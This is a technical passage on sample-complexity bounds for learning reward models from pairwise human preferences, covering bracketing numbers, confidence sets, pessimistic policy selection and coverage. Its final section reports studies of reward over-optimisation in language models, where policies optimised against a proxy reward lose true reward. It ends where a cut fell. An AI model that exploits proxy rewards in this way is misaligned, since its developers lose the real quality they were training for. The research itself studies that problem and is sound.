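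As in the linear proof, the factor $1/\gamma^2$ is larger than necessary when comparisons are lopsided. For the logistic link, $h_i^2$ is at least about $\gamma/5$ times the squared error in the reward difference, and using this directly replaces $1/\gamma^2$ with $5/\gamma$. The two factors are nearly equal when reward differences reach 1, but when the differences reach 5, the bound with $5/\gamma$ requires about 30 times fewer comparisons.

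If the pairs are drawn independently from some distribution, taking expectations over them as well gives the same bound for new pairs from that distribution. As with linear rewards, the bound covers only the kinds of pairs that people compare.

### Counting an infinite class

If the reward class is infinite, so is $\log N$, but many rewards in the class give nearly the same choice probabilities. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) group such rewards into brackets. An $\varepsilon$-bracket is a pair of functions $g^1 \le g^2$ that each assign a number to both possible answers for every pair of trajectories. For each pair of trajectories, the gaps between $g^1$ and $g^2$ on the two answers must sum to at most $\varepsilon$. A reward belongs to the bracket if its choice probabilities always lie between $g^1$ and $g^2$. The bracketing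 number $\mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of $\varepsilon$-brackets that together contain the whole class.

Brackets suit likelihoods because logarithms magnify differences between small probabilities. Suppose two rewards give an answer probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001. These are close, but if a judge gives that answer, the log-likelihoods differ by 6.9. A bound on one reward's log-likelihood therefore may not carry over to nearby rewards. The upper function $g^2$ solves this because it gives the data at least as high a likelihood as any reward in the bracket. Its values sum to at most $1+\varepsilon$, so it behaves almost like a probability distribution. With $\varepsilon = 1/n$, the excess over $n$ comparisons contributes a factor of at most $(1+1/n)^n < e$. The finite-class bound therefore still holds with $\mathcal{N}(1/n)$ in place of $N$ and slightly larger constants.

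For linear rewards with $d$ weights, $\|\theta\| \le B$ and $\|\phi\| \le R$, Zhan and colleagues show that $\log\mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)$ is of order $d\log(BR/\varepsilon)$. To see why, place a grid of points in the ball of weights so that every $\theta$ is within $\varepsilon/(2R)$ of some point. Moving to that point changes any reward difference by at most $\varepsilon$ and any choice probability by at most $\varepsilon/4$, because the logistic curve's slope never exceeds $\frac14$. Adding and subtracting $\varepsilon/4$ around the point's probabilities gives a bracket of total width $\varepsilon$. A ball in $d$ dimensions needs at most $(1+4BR/\varepsilon)^d$ such points, so

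$$\log \mathcal{N}(\varepsilon) \le d\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{4BR}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

This generality increases the number of comparisons required. With 768 weights and reward differences of at most 2, the bound designed for linear rewards requires about 279,000 comparisons for a root-mean-square error of 0.5. The bracketing bound requires about ten million, because $2\log(4n) \approx 35$ multiplies $d$.

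### Rewards that fit almost as well

The same calculation produces a confidence set. Zhan and colleagues keep every reward whose log-likelihood is within a slack $\zeta$ of the maximum:

$$\mathcal{C} = \big\{\, r \in \mathcal{R} : \ell_n(r) \ge \ell_n(\hat r) - \zeta \,\big\}.$$

For a finite class, a slack of $\zeta = \log(N/\delta)$ is enough to include the true reward with probability at least $1-\delta$. Under the true reward, the likelihood ratio of any fixed candidate to the true reward has mean 1, so it exceeds $N/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/N$. By a union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no candidate's log-likelihood exceeds that of the true reward by more than $\log(N/\delta)$. For an infinite class, the same argument applies to the upper functions of the brackets, and the slack becomes $\log(\mathcal{N}(1/n)/\delta)+1$.

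In the two-response example with 70 wins in 100, let the candidate reward differences be 0, 0.5, 0.85, 1 and 2. With $\delta = 0.05$ the slack is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. The maximum log-likelihood is −61.09, so the set keeps candidates whose log-likelihood is above −65.7. It contains 0.5, 0.85 and 1 and excludes 0 and 2.

This set requires no feature vectors, unlike the ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$ used for linear rewards. Zhan and colleagues allow rewards to depend on a whole trajectory, and they choose a policy that does well under the least favourable reward function in the set.

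All rewards in the set are close to the truth on the compared pairs. By the finite-class inequality, if a reward's log-likelihood is within $\zeta$ of the maximum, its squared distances sum to at most $2\log(N/\delta)+\zeta$. The same bound applies when training stops before reaching the maximum. For example, if the average loss over 10,000 comparisons is 0.001 above the minimum, then $\zeta = 10$, and the error bound in the numerical example rises from 0.23 to 0.28. A fixed gap in average loss adds a fixed amount to the bound on the average squared distance, regardless of $n$.

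### Choosing the size of the class

These bounds all assume that the class contains the true reward function. A larger class is more likely to contain it but also increases $\log N$. When the class does not contain it, the error has two parts. Approximation error is how far the best member of the class is from the true reward function, and estimation error comes from finding a good member with limited data.

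Suppose the reward difference between two responses rises linearly from −1 to 1 as some feature of the prompt goes from 0 to 1. An analyst who doesn't know this divides the feature's range into $k$ equal bins and estimates one reward difference per bin. The mean squared approximation error is then about $1/(3k^2)$, and the mean squared estimation error is about $4.35\,k/n$.

| Bins | Approximation error | Estimation error, 1,000 comparisons | Total, 1,000 comparisons | Total, 100,000 comparisons |
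|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.004 | 0.338 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| 25 | 0.0005 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.0016 |

A single bin has almost no estimation error, but more data can't reduce its approximation error. The best number of bins is about 5 with 1,000 comparisons and 25 with 100,000, so the reward class should grow with the data. The problem is much harder when the reward depends on several features. Five bins for each of ten features would give 9.8 million cells, most of them without data.

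### Smooth rewards and neural networks

Luo and colleagues analyse the same trade-off for neural networks, with a finite set of actions and states described by $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. They assume that, for each action, the true reward is a smooth function of the state: its partial derivatives up to order $\lfloor\beta\rfloor$ are bounded, and those of order $\lfloor\beta\rfloor$ differ between any two states by at most a constant times the distance between the states, raised to the power $\beta - \lfloor\beta\rfloor$. The analysis covers the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models and some models with ties. The rewards of all actions in a state must sum to zero, which removes the free constant.

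Let $\ell(r)$ be the expected log-likelihood per comparison, let $\hat\ell(r)$ be its average in the data, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of networks. Luo and colleagues split the loss in likelihood as follows:

$$\ell(r^*)-\ell(\hat r) \le 2\sup_{r\in\mathcal{F}}\big|\ell(r)-\hat\ell(r)\big| + \inf_{r\in\mathcal{F}}\big[\ell(r^*)-\ell(r)\big].$$

The first term bounds the estimation error and the second is the approximation error. The networks are fully connected, with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The estimation term grows with the square root of depth times the number of weights. A network has roughly width squared times depth weights, so, apart from logarithms and constants, both terms depend on its size only through the product $q$ of width and depth:

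$$\text{estimation} \approx \frac{q}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \text{approximation} \approx q^{-2\beta/d}.$$

The two terms balance when $q$ is about $n^{d/(2d+4\beta)}$, and both are then of order $n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$. As $n$ grows, Luo and colleagues increase only the network's depth, because the number of weights grows quadratically with width but linearly with depth.

If people compare every pair of actions often enough, the loss in likelihood also controls the squared error in the reward, which shrinks at the same rate up to logarithms. With ten inputs and $\beta = 2$, the rate is $n^{-1/7}$, so halving the bound takes 128 times as many comparisons. In ordinary regression, the squared error for equally smooth functions can shrink as fast as $n^{-2\beta/(d+2\beta)}$, which is $n^{-2/7}$ in this example. The slower rate probably comes from the proof, since the uniform gap between $\ell$ and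 $\hat\ell$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, while the likelihood-ratio argument for finite classes gives a rate of $1/n$.

The theorem is also far from the language-model setting because it treats each action's reward as a separate function, so what the network learns about one response does not inform its reward estimate for a similar response. The bound grows with the number of actions. Even with the best possible spread of comparisons, it is about 22,000 times larger for 1,000 actions than for two.

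### When preferences are clear

A policy needs only to pick the right action, which is easier if the best action is usually much better than the rest. Luo and colleagues express this as a margin condition. Across states $x$, for every action $a$ other than the best one $\pi^*(x)$ and every $t$ between 0 and $\frac12$,

$$P_x\Big( P\big(\pi^*(x) \succ a \mid x\big) - \tfrac12 \le t \Big) \le c\, t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)} .$$

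A larger $\alpha$ means that the better of two actions has a win rate near 50% in fewer states. If this win rate is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across states, the condition holds with $\alpha = \frac12$ and $c = 2$, and a tenth of the states have a win rate below 55%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the condition also limits how often the reward gap between the best and second-best actions is small.

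They then prove that the greedy policy's regret is at most a constant times

$$\big(\|\hat r - r^*\|^2\big)^{1/(3-2\alpha)},$$

where $\|\hat r - r^*\|^2$ is the squared error summed over actions and averaged over states. Without the margin condition, their exponent is $\frac13$. The proof separates states by whether the reward gap is above or below a threshold $\eta$. Below it, a mistake between two actions costs at most $\eta$, and the margin condition makes such states rare. Above it, the policy errs only if the reward estimate is off by at least about $\eta$, which Markov's inequality makes unlikely. Choosing $\eta$ to balance the two contributions gives the exponent.

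A simpler argument gives a better bound when preferences are not very clear. The greedy policy's loss in any state is at most the sum of the reward errors for the best action and the chosen one, so the regret is at most $\sqrt2\,\|\hat r-r^*\|$. This gives an exponent of $\frac12$ without a margin condition, and Luo and colleagues' theorem improves on it only when $\alpha > \frac12$.

Combining the two arguments gives a better result for every $\alpha$. Losses below $\eta$ contribute at most a constant times $\eta^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. A loss $g$ above $\eta$ is at most $g^2/\eta$, so these losses contribute at most $2\|\hat r - r^*\|^2/\eta$. Choosing $\eta$ to balance the two bounds gives an exponent of $1/(2-\alpha)$ on $\|\hat r - r^*\|^2$.

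| $\alpha$ | Exponent from Luo and colleagues | Exponent from the combined argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 4/5 | 5/7 | 5/6 |
| approaching 1 | approaching 1 | approaching 1 |

Luo and colleagues' final bound for neural networks applies their exponent to the error rate, so the bound on regret shrinks as $n^{-\beta/((d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha))}$, up to logarithms. With ten inputs, $\beta=2$ and $\alpha=\frac12$, halving this bound takes about 16,000 times as many comparisons, compared with about 1,400 times as many under the combined argument.

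Their experiments used two actions and ten inputs, with a true reward built from sine functions. They trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 comparisons, repeating each configuration 50 times. As the trade-off predicts, regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, but a wide range of sizes came close to the best result. For this many comparisons and $\beta = 2$, the theorem prescribes a network about a million units wide and 48,000 layers deep, so it is useful for understanding how error scales but not for choosing a network.

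In a second experiment, they replaced the win probabilities of 10% to 80% of the training comparisons with random values between 40% and 60%. The noisier labels raised regret and made it vary more between runs, but this doesn't test the margin condition directly, because the true rewards stayed the same. If the replaced comparisons are a random sample, the average win probability moves toward one half without crossing it, so with unlimited data the greedy policy would still be correct.

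### Bounds that do not vanish

Some published bounds for nonlinear rewards stay above zero even with infinite data. Zhu and colleagues extended their linear analysis to rewards whose gradient and second derivative with respect to the weights have norms of at most $b_1$ and $b_2$. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the resulting bound has the form

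$$\alpha_1\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha_2^2\, n} + \Big(\lambda + \frac{b_2}{\alpha_2} + b_1 b_2 B\Big)B^2},$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are constants. The terms with $b_2$ don't depend on $n$, so they remain unless the reward is linear in the weights.

The leftover comes from the second sum in the Hessian, which multiplies each prediction error by the second derivative of the reward difference. Zhu and colleagues replace this sum with its largest possible value. At the true weights, however, the prediction errors have mean zero, so their weighted average shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Chen and colleagues use this fact, and then limit how much the sum can change between the true weights and the estimate. If $u$ is the estimation error in the norm given by the gradients of the reward differences, they obtain an inequality of the form

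$$a_2u^2 - a_1u + a_0 \ge 0,$$

where $a_0$ is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The error must therefore lie below the smaller root or above the larger one. The smaller root goes to zero as $n$ grows, and a limit on the weight bound $B$ rules out the larger one.

The repair requires that the class contain the true reward and that the second derivatives be bounded and change smoothly with the weights, which excludes ReLU networks. The gradients of the reward differences must also span every direction in weight space. The earlier two-weight network with reward $w_1w_2\phi$ violates this last condition, as does any network with more weights than comparisons.

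The limit on $B$ is also severe. It shrinks at least as fast as $1/d^2$ if the bounds on the derivatives stay fixed. If those bounds all equal 1, a network with 84 weights, as in one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, would need a weight vector shorter than 0.00003. So the theorem shows that the leftover term can be avoided near the truth, but it doesn't cover training large networks from scratch.

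Optimisation can also add a term to the error bound that more data doesn't reduce. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* lets judges call two trajectories incomparable, for example when one is faster and the other safer. With two or more objectives, no model that handles this answer sensibly has a loss that is convex in the reward differences. The paper proves that the global minimiser's predicted answer probabilities converge to the true ones. For a local minimum, the bound contains an extra term proportional to how often judges answer "incomparable". This is an upper bound, so a local minimum may be much better than it suggests. For two objectives and a fixed number of features, the paper also gives a method that finds the global minimum, when one exists, by solving a series of convex problems. The number of these problems grows polynomially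 with the amount of data.

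## How data coverage turns reward error into regret

The error bounds for linear and general reward classes limit the average error over the pairs people compared. A policy can choose responses that rarely or never appeared in those pairs, and maximising an estimated reward tends to select the responses whose rewards are most overestimated. The resulting regret depends on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons can be used to estimate the reward differences that determine a policy's value.

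### A greedy policy that does not improve with data

Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt, four actions and true weights $\theta^* = (-1,\ 0.1,\ 0.9)$. The third feature is always zero, and its weight is there only to make the weights sum to zero.

| Action | Features | True reward | Estimated reward if $a_2$ beats $a_3$ (large $n$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
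| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between $a_1$ and $a_2$, which differ only in the second feature. The other is between $a_2$ and $a_3$, which differ only in the first. The reward of $a_2$ is 1 lower than that of $a_3$, but $a_2$ still has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the likelihood always increases with $\theta_1$, so only the norm bound, here $B = 2$, limits the estimate. The estimate of $\theta_1$ is then about 1.36, although the true weight is −1.

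A positive $\hat\theta_1$ ranks $a_1$ above $a_4$ and $a_2$ above $a_3$, so the greedy policy picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ and incurs regret of at least 1. If $a_1$ beats $a_2$ nearly every time, the norm bound can force $\hat\theta_1$ below zero, but the probability of this is at most about 2%. The expected regret therefore stays near 0.27 however large $n$ becomes. Zhu and colleagues state the weaker figure of 0.1 because their proof adds the unnecessary condition $\hat\theta_2 < 0.5$.

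Comparing $a_1$ with $a_2$ more often doesn't help, because those comparisons carry no information about $\theta_1$. Shrinking the estimate with a ridge penalty doesn't help either, because $\hat\theta_1$ would stay positive and the greedy policy would make the same choice. Repeating the neglected comparison, between $a_2$ and $a_3$, does help. With twenty of these comparisons, the chance that $a_2$ wins more than half is 0.7%.

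Zhu and colleagues simulated this problem with 100 repetitions at each sample size. As the sample size grew, the greedy policy continued to perform poorly, while the regret of the pessimistic method described below fell towards zero. The simulation uses the constructed example, so it checks the proof but doesn't measure how often real datasets are this unbalanced.

To see what went wrong in general, write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$. The regret of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ is

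$$\big[J_{r^*}(\pi^*) - J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J_{\hat r}(\pi^*) - J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) - J_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive for the greedy policy, because that policy maximises $J_{\hat r}$. The other two brackets measure how much the estimate undervalues the best policy and how much it overvalues the learned one. A guarantee for the greedy policy must bound this overvaluation for whichever policy turns out to be greedy, which is difficult unless the data cover every policy that could be.

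### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues replace the estimated value of each policy with a lower bound on its true value. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute $\hat\theta$ and form the confidence set $\Theta$ of weights with $\|\theta - \hat\theta\|_{W+\lambda I} \le f$, where $f$ is the right-hand side of the parameter-error bound for linear rewards.
2. Choose a reference vector $v$ and subtract it from the average features $\bar\phi_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}[\phi(x,\pi(x))]$ of each policy.
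3. Find each policy's worst-case value relative to the reference,
$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta\in\Theta} \theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi - v) = \hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi - v) - f\,\|\bar\phi_\pi - v\|_{(W+\lambda I)^{-1}} .$$
4. Return the policy with the largest $\hat J(\pi)$.

The closed form in step 3 ignores the bound on the length of $\theta$; enforcing that bound could only raise the minimum. The closed form is a concave function of the average features, so maximising it is a convex problem if policies may randomise over a finite list of responses.

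The guarantee follows from the three brackets, with $\hat J$ in place of $J_{\hat r}$ and every value measured relative to the reference. With probability at least $1-\delta$ the true weights lie in $\Theta$. The worst-case value of the learned policy is then no higher than its true value, so the overvaluation bracket is at most zero. The middle bracket is at most zero by step 4. What remains is the undervaluation of the best policy, which is at most twice its penalty:

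$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi) \le 2f\,\Lambda, \qquad \Lambda = \|\bar\phi_{\pi^*} - v\|_{(W+\lambda I)^{-1}} .$$

$\Lambda$ is the concentrability coefficient. It depends only on the best policy, so the data need not cover bad policies. The bound also holds if any other policy replaces $\pi^*$ on both sides, which is useful when the data cover the best policy poorly but a slightly worse one well.

Suppose the best policy differs from the reference along a direction that appears in a fraction $q$ of the comparisons, and the other comparisons carry no information about it. Then $\Lambda = 1/\sqrt q$ when $\lambda = 0$, and the effective number of comparisons is $n/\Lambda^2 = qn$. In the four-action problem with $v = 0$, the effective number is $n-1$ for $a_4$ and 1 for $a_2$. Whenever the true weights are in the set, the worst-case values of $a_1$ and $a_2$ are negative and that of $a_3$ is zero,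 so the pessimistic policy picks $a_3$ or $a_4$ and loses at most 0.1. Choosing $a_4$ requires evidence that $\theta_2 > 0$. The estimate of $\theta_2$ has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt n$, so a 95% interval around 0.1 excludes zero only after about 1,500 comparisons.

No method can do much better in general. Zhu and colleagues prove that for $d > 6$, $\Lambda \ge 2$ and $n$ at least a constant times $d\Lambda^2$, there are features for which every method has worst-case regret of at least order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. Their construction has $d/3$ prompts with three responses each. One response has a reward of zero. The rewards of the other two differ by a small amount $\Delta$, and either may be the better one. Only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons involve one of these two. That leaves about $6n/(d\Lambda^2)$ informative comparisons per prompt, too few to determine the sign of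 a difference smaller than order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. The upper bound depends on $d$, $n$ and $\Lambda$ in the same way, but it also contains a factor $1/\gamma$, which Zhu and colleagues treat as a constant when they call the method optimal.

### Why a reference must be subtracted

Comparisons determine only reward differences, so a lower bound on the reward of a single response can be useless. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions whose features are $\phi(a_0) = (1,1)$ and $\phi(a_1) = (1,0)$. The difference is $(0,1)$, so the data never inform the first weight and

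$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $v = 0$, the coefficient for $a_0$ is $\sqrt{1/\lambda + 1/(1+\lambda)}$, which is 10.05 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. With $v = \phi(a_1)$, only the difference $(0,1)$ remains, and the coefficient is at most 1. The first weight adds the same unknown amount to both actions, so uncertainty about it does not affect the choice between them.

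Subtracting a constant vector leaves the greedy policy unchanged but can change the pessimistic one, although Zhu and colleagues remark that it doesn't change the resulting policy. Suppose $\hat\theta_2 = 0.3$, $f = 0.5$ and $\lambda$ is negligible. With $a_1$ as the reference, $a_0$ has a worst-case value of −0.2 and $a_1$ has 0, so the method picks $a_1$. With $a_0$ as the reference, $a_1$ has a worst-case value of −0.8 and the method picks $a_0$. The method defaults to the reference and picks another policy only when the evidence for it is strong enough.

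They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. In their four-action problem, that vector belongs to $a_2$, the worst action, which appears in every comparison. The case for switching from $a_2$ to $a_3$ or $a_4$ depends on $\theta_1$, which only one comparison informs. One comparison cannot rule out a positive $\theta_1$ at any useful confidence level, so the pessimistic method stays with $a_2$ or moves to $a_1$. It loses at least 1 whichever way that comparison goes, which is worse than the greedy policy's average. Pessimism protects against doing worse than the reference, so it gives little protection when the reference is bad. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because $\Lambda$ is now about $\sqrt n$ and the bound is vacuous.

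### Pessimism for general reward classes

Zhan and colleagues extend the method to general reward classes and whole trajectories with an algorithm called FREEHAND. In place of an ellipsoid around the weights, it uses their confidence set $\mathcal{C}$ of rewards that fit almost as well as the best one. Given a reference distribution $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over trajectories, it returns

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{C}}\ \Big( J_r(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(\tau)] \Big).$$

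Let the two trajectories in each comparison come from distributions $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, and write $e(\tau) = r^*(\tau) - r(\tau)$ for the error of a candidate $r$. The concentrability coefficient of a target policy $\pi$ is

$$C(\pi) = \sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[e(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e(\tau)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau_0\sim\mu_0,\,\tau_1\sim\mu_1}\big[(e(\tau_0)-e(\tau_1))^2\big]}}\,,$$

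or zero if this is negative. The numerator is the error that matters for the target policy, and the denominator is the error that the comparisons can detect. A large value means that some candidate fits the comparisons well but misjudges the target. Their main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_{r^*}(\pi) - J_{r^*}(\hat\pi) \le c\,\frac{C(\pi)}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}(1/n)/\delta)}{n}},$$

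where $c$ is a constant and $\mathcal{N}$ is the bracketing number that measures the size of the reward class. It assumes that the class contains the true reward and that all rewards lie in a fixed range. For linear rewards it recovers the bound of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates and 10,000 comparisons, every reward in the confidence set has a root-mean-square error of at most 0.28 over the compared pairs. If the coefficient is computed on those pairs, the regret is at most $0.28\,C(\pi)$. A coefficient of 1 gives a usable bound of 0.28, but a coefficient of 3.6 gives a bound larger than the reward range of 1.

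If the target policy is the reference, $C(\pi) = 0$, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the reference. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend taking $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to be one of the distributions that generated the data. The learner can estimate the average reward under this distribution from the recorded trajectories, which adds a term of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ to the bound.

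If the transition probabilities are unknown, FREEHAND estimates them by maximum likelihood too, builds a confidence set for each step and minimises over rewards and transitions together. For trajectories of $H$ steps with rewards up to $r_{\max}$, the bound gains a term of order

$$H\,r_{\max}\,C_P\sqrt{\frac{\log(H\mathcal{N}_P/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal{N}_P$ measures the size of the transition class. The coefficient $C_P$ measures how well the data cover the states and actions that the target policy visits at each single step.

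The difficulty is computation. Finding the worst reward in $\mathcal{C}$ for each policy, then the best policy against it, is hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest a relaxation that replaces the hard limit on the likelihood with a penalty:

$$\max_\pi \min_r\ J_r(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\ell_n(r).$$

Training alternates between two kinds of gradient step. The first updates the policy to increase its reward. The second updates the reward function to lower the reward of the policy's own trajectories and raise that of reference trajectories, while still fitting the comparisons well. (The policy gradient needs the derivative of the log-probability of each action, but the paper's printed formula omits the logarithm.) The paper gives no convergence result for this procedure.

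*Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) comes closer to a practical method with a guarantee. The method penalises candidate rewards and transitions for differing from the maximum-likelihood ones on the recorded data. In each round, it finds the model that is worst for the current policy once the penalty is included, then shifts the policy towards actions that do well under that model. After $T$ rounds with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, optimisation adds an error of order $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{A}|/T}$. The paper reports results competitive with the best existing methods on eight simulated robot-arm tasks with real human feedback.

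The theory has three limitations. The bound includes a second coverage coefficient for the policies that the algorithm passes through during training, so covering a good target policy isn't enough to make the bound small. The theorem also sets the penalty weights in proportion to the coverage coefficients, which a user doesn't know. Finally, it assumes that each round solves the inner minimisation exactly, but this problem is non-convex for neural networks.

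### Whole trajectories and single steps

Standard offline reinforcement learning, where the data record a reward at every step, often needs only step-by-step coverage. The usual coefficient $C_{\mathrm{st}}$ is the largest ratio of how often the target policy takes an action in a state at a given step to how often the data contain that action in that state at that step. The trajectory coefficient $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the largest ratio of a whole trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability under the data distribution. Zhan and colleagues show that $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ can equal $C^H$ when $C_{\mathrm{st}} = C$.

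Suppose the policy that collected the data chose uniformly at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the target policy always takes the first action. The ratio of the target policy's probability to the data-collecting policy's is 2 at each step, but $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ for the whole trajectory. About one recorded trajectory in a million matches the target's.

This matters most when the reward can be any function of the trajectory. With $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}} = \mu_1$, the coefficient $C(\pi)$ is at most $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tr}}}$, which is 1,024 here. If the reward is a sum of separate unknown rewards for the 20 steps, $C(\pi)$ is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, because random choices contrast the two actions independently at every step. A restricted reward class can therefore remove the exponential factor if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

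However, the learner can still fail when rewards are additive. Consider a task with two steps, each with actions A and B, where the data contain only the trajectories AB and BA, equally often. Each action appears half the time at each step, so $C_{\mathrm{st}} = 2$ for the policies that always take A or always take B. Suppose either A earns ½ at both steps and B earns nothing, or the reverse. In both cases, AB and BA each have a total reward of ½ and win half the comparisons, so no amount of this data can distinguish the two cases. Every policy has an expected regret of at least ½ in one of them. If the data recorded the reward at each step, a single trajectory would be enough to tell them apart.

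Zhan and colleagues prove a general version. For every $C > 1$ and $H \ge 2$, there are problems with step-by-step rewards and $C_{\mathrm{st}} \le C$ in which every method has regret at least of order $\min\{C-1, 1\}$, however many comparisons it has. They also prove that if $C_{\mathrm{tr}} \le C$, the worst-case regret of every method is at least of order $\min\{C-1, \sqrt{(C-1)/n}\}$. FREEHAND nearly matches this second bound in its dependence on $C$ and $n$ when $n$ is large.

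Asking people to compare single actions avoids the rapid growth in trajectory ratios but makes pessimism harder to apply. If judges compare actions by the long-run reward that follows when all later choices are optimal, their comparisons give information about each action's value under the optimal policy. A pessimistic method needs a lower bound on the value of every candidate policy. Zhu and colleagues leave this case open. Zhan and colleagues handle it with a greedy policy, assuming that the best action is usually clearly better than the others.

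### Over-optimisation in trained models

The best-known measurements of this problem in language models come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the proxies. This allowed them to measure the gold reward at every stage. They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting policy $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

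$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)} .$$

As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gain under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy model and its training data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and, if the fit holds that far, returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Best-of-$k$ sampling, which draws $k$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, both improved and over-optimised faster than reinforcement learning for a given KL divergence. Larger policies gained less from optimisation and over-optimised by about the same amount.

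Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the same formula describes methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The formula had half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have worsened it.

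How far one can safely optimise should depend on the amount of preference data, and Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The learner has $n$ comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and may move at most $K$ in KL divergence from a starting policy that ignores reward. Its expected gain over the starting policy satisfies

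$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pn)\}} .$$

The divergence limit follows from an inequality for relative entropy, which bounds the gain by $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every $t > 0$. The smallest of these bounds is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data limit holds because $n$ comparisons involve at most $2n$ responses, and every other response has only average expected reward. On average, at most $2pn$ of the compared responses are candidates for a given prompt, and the expected maximum of that many normal rewards grows like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pn)}$.

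To show that this growth is achievable, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2n}$ responses, rank the responses by wins, and pick the top-ranked member of a random subset small enough to stay within the divergence limit. The gain is then close to $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2n})\}}$ when $K$ and $\log(p\sqrt{2n})$ are both large. The same result holds for noisy Bradley–Terry judgements.

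The data limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. With $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300{,}000$, it is 4.17, and ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.69. Aouad and colleagues call the upper and lower bounds tight to within a factor of $\sqrt2$, but this requires $p$ to stay fixed while $n$ becomes very large. In this example, the leading term of the lower bound is 2.02, less than half the upper bound. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow like $\log(pn)$, which is 8.0 here, about the divergence of best-of-8,192 sampling by the usual formula, $\log k - (k-1)/k$.

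Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each, using best-of-$k$ sampling and a reweighting of the sampled responses that imitates KL-penalised training. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any strength of optimisation, then fitted four growth laws to the results. The table gives the fraction of variance that each law explains.

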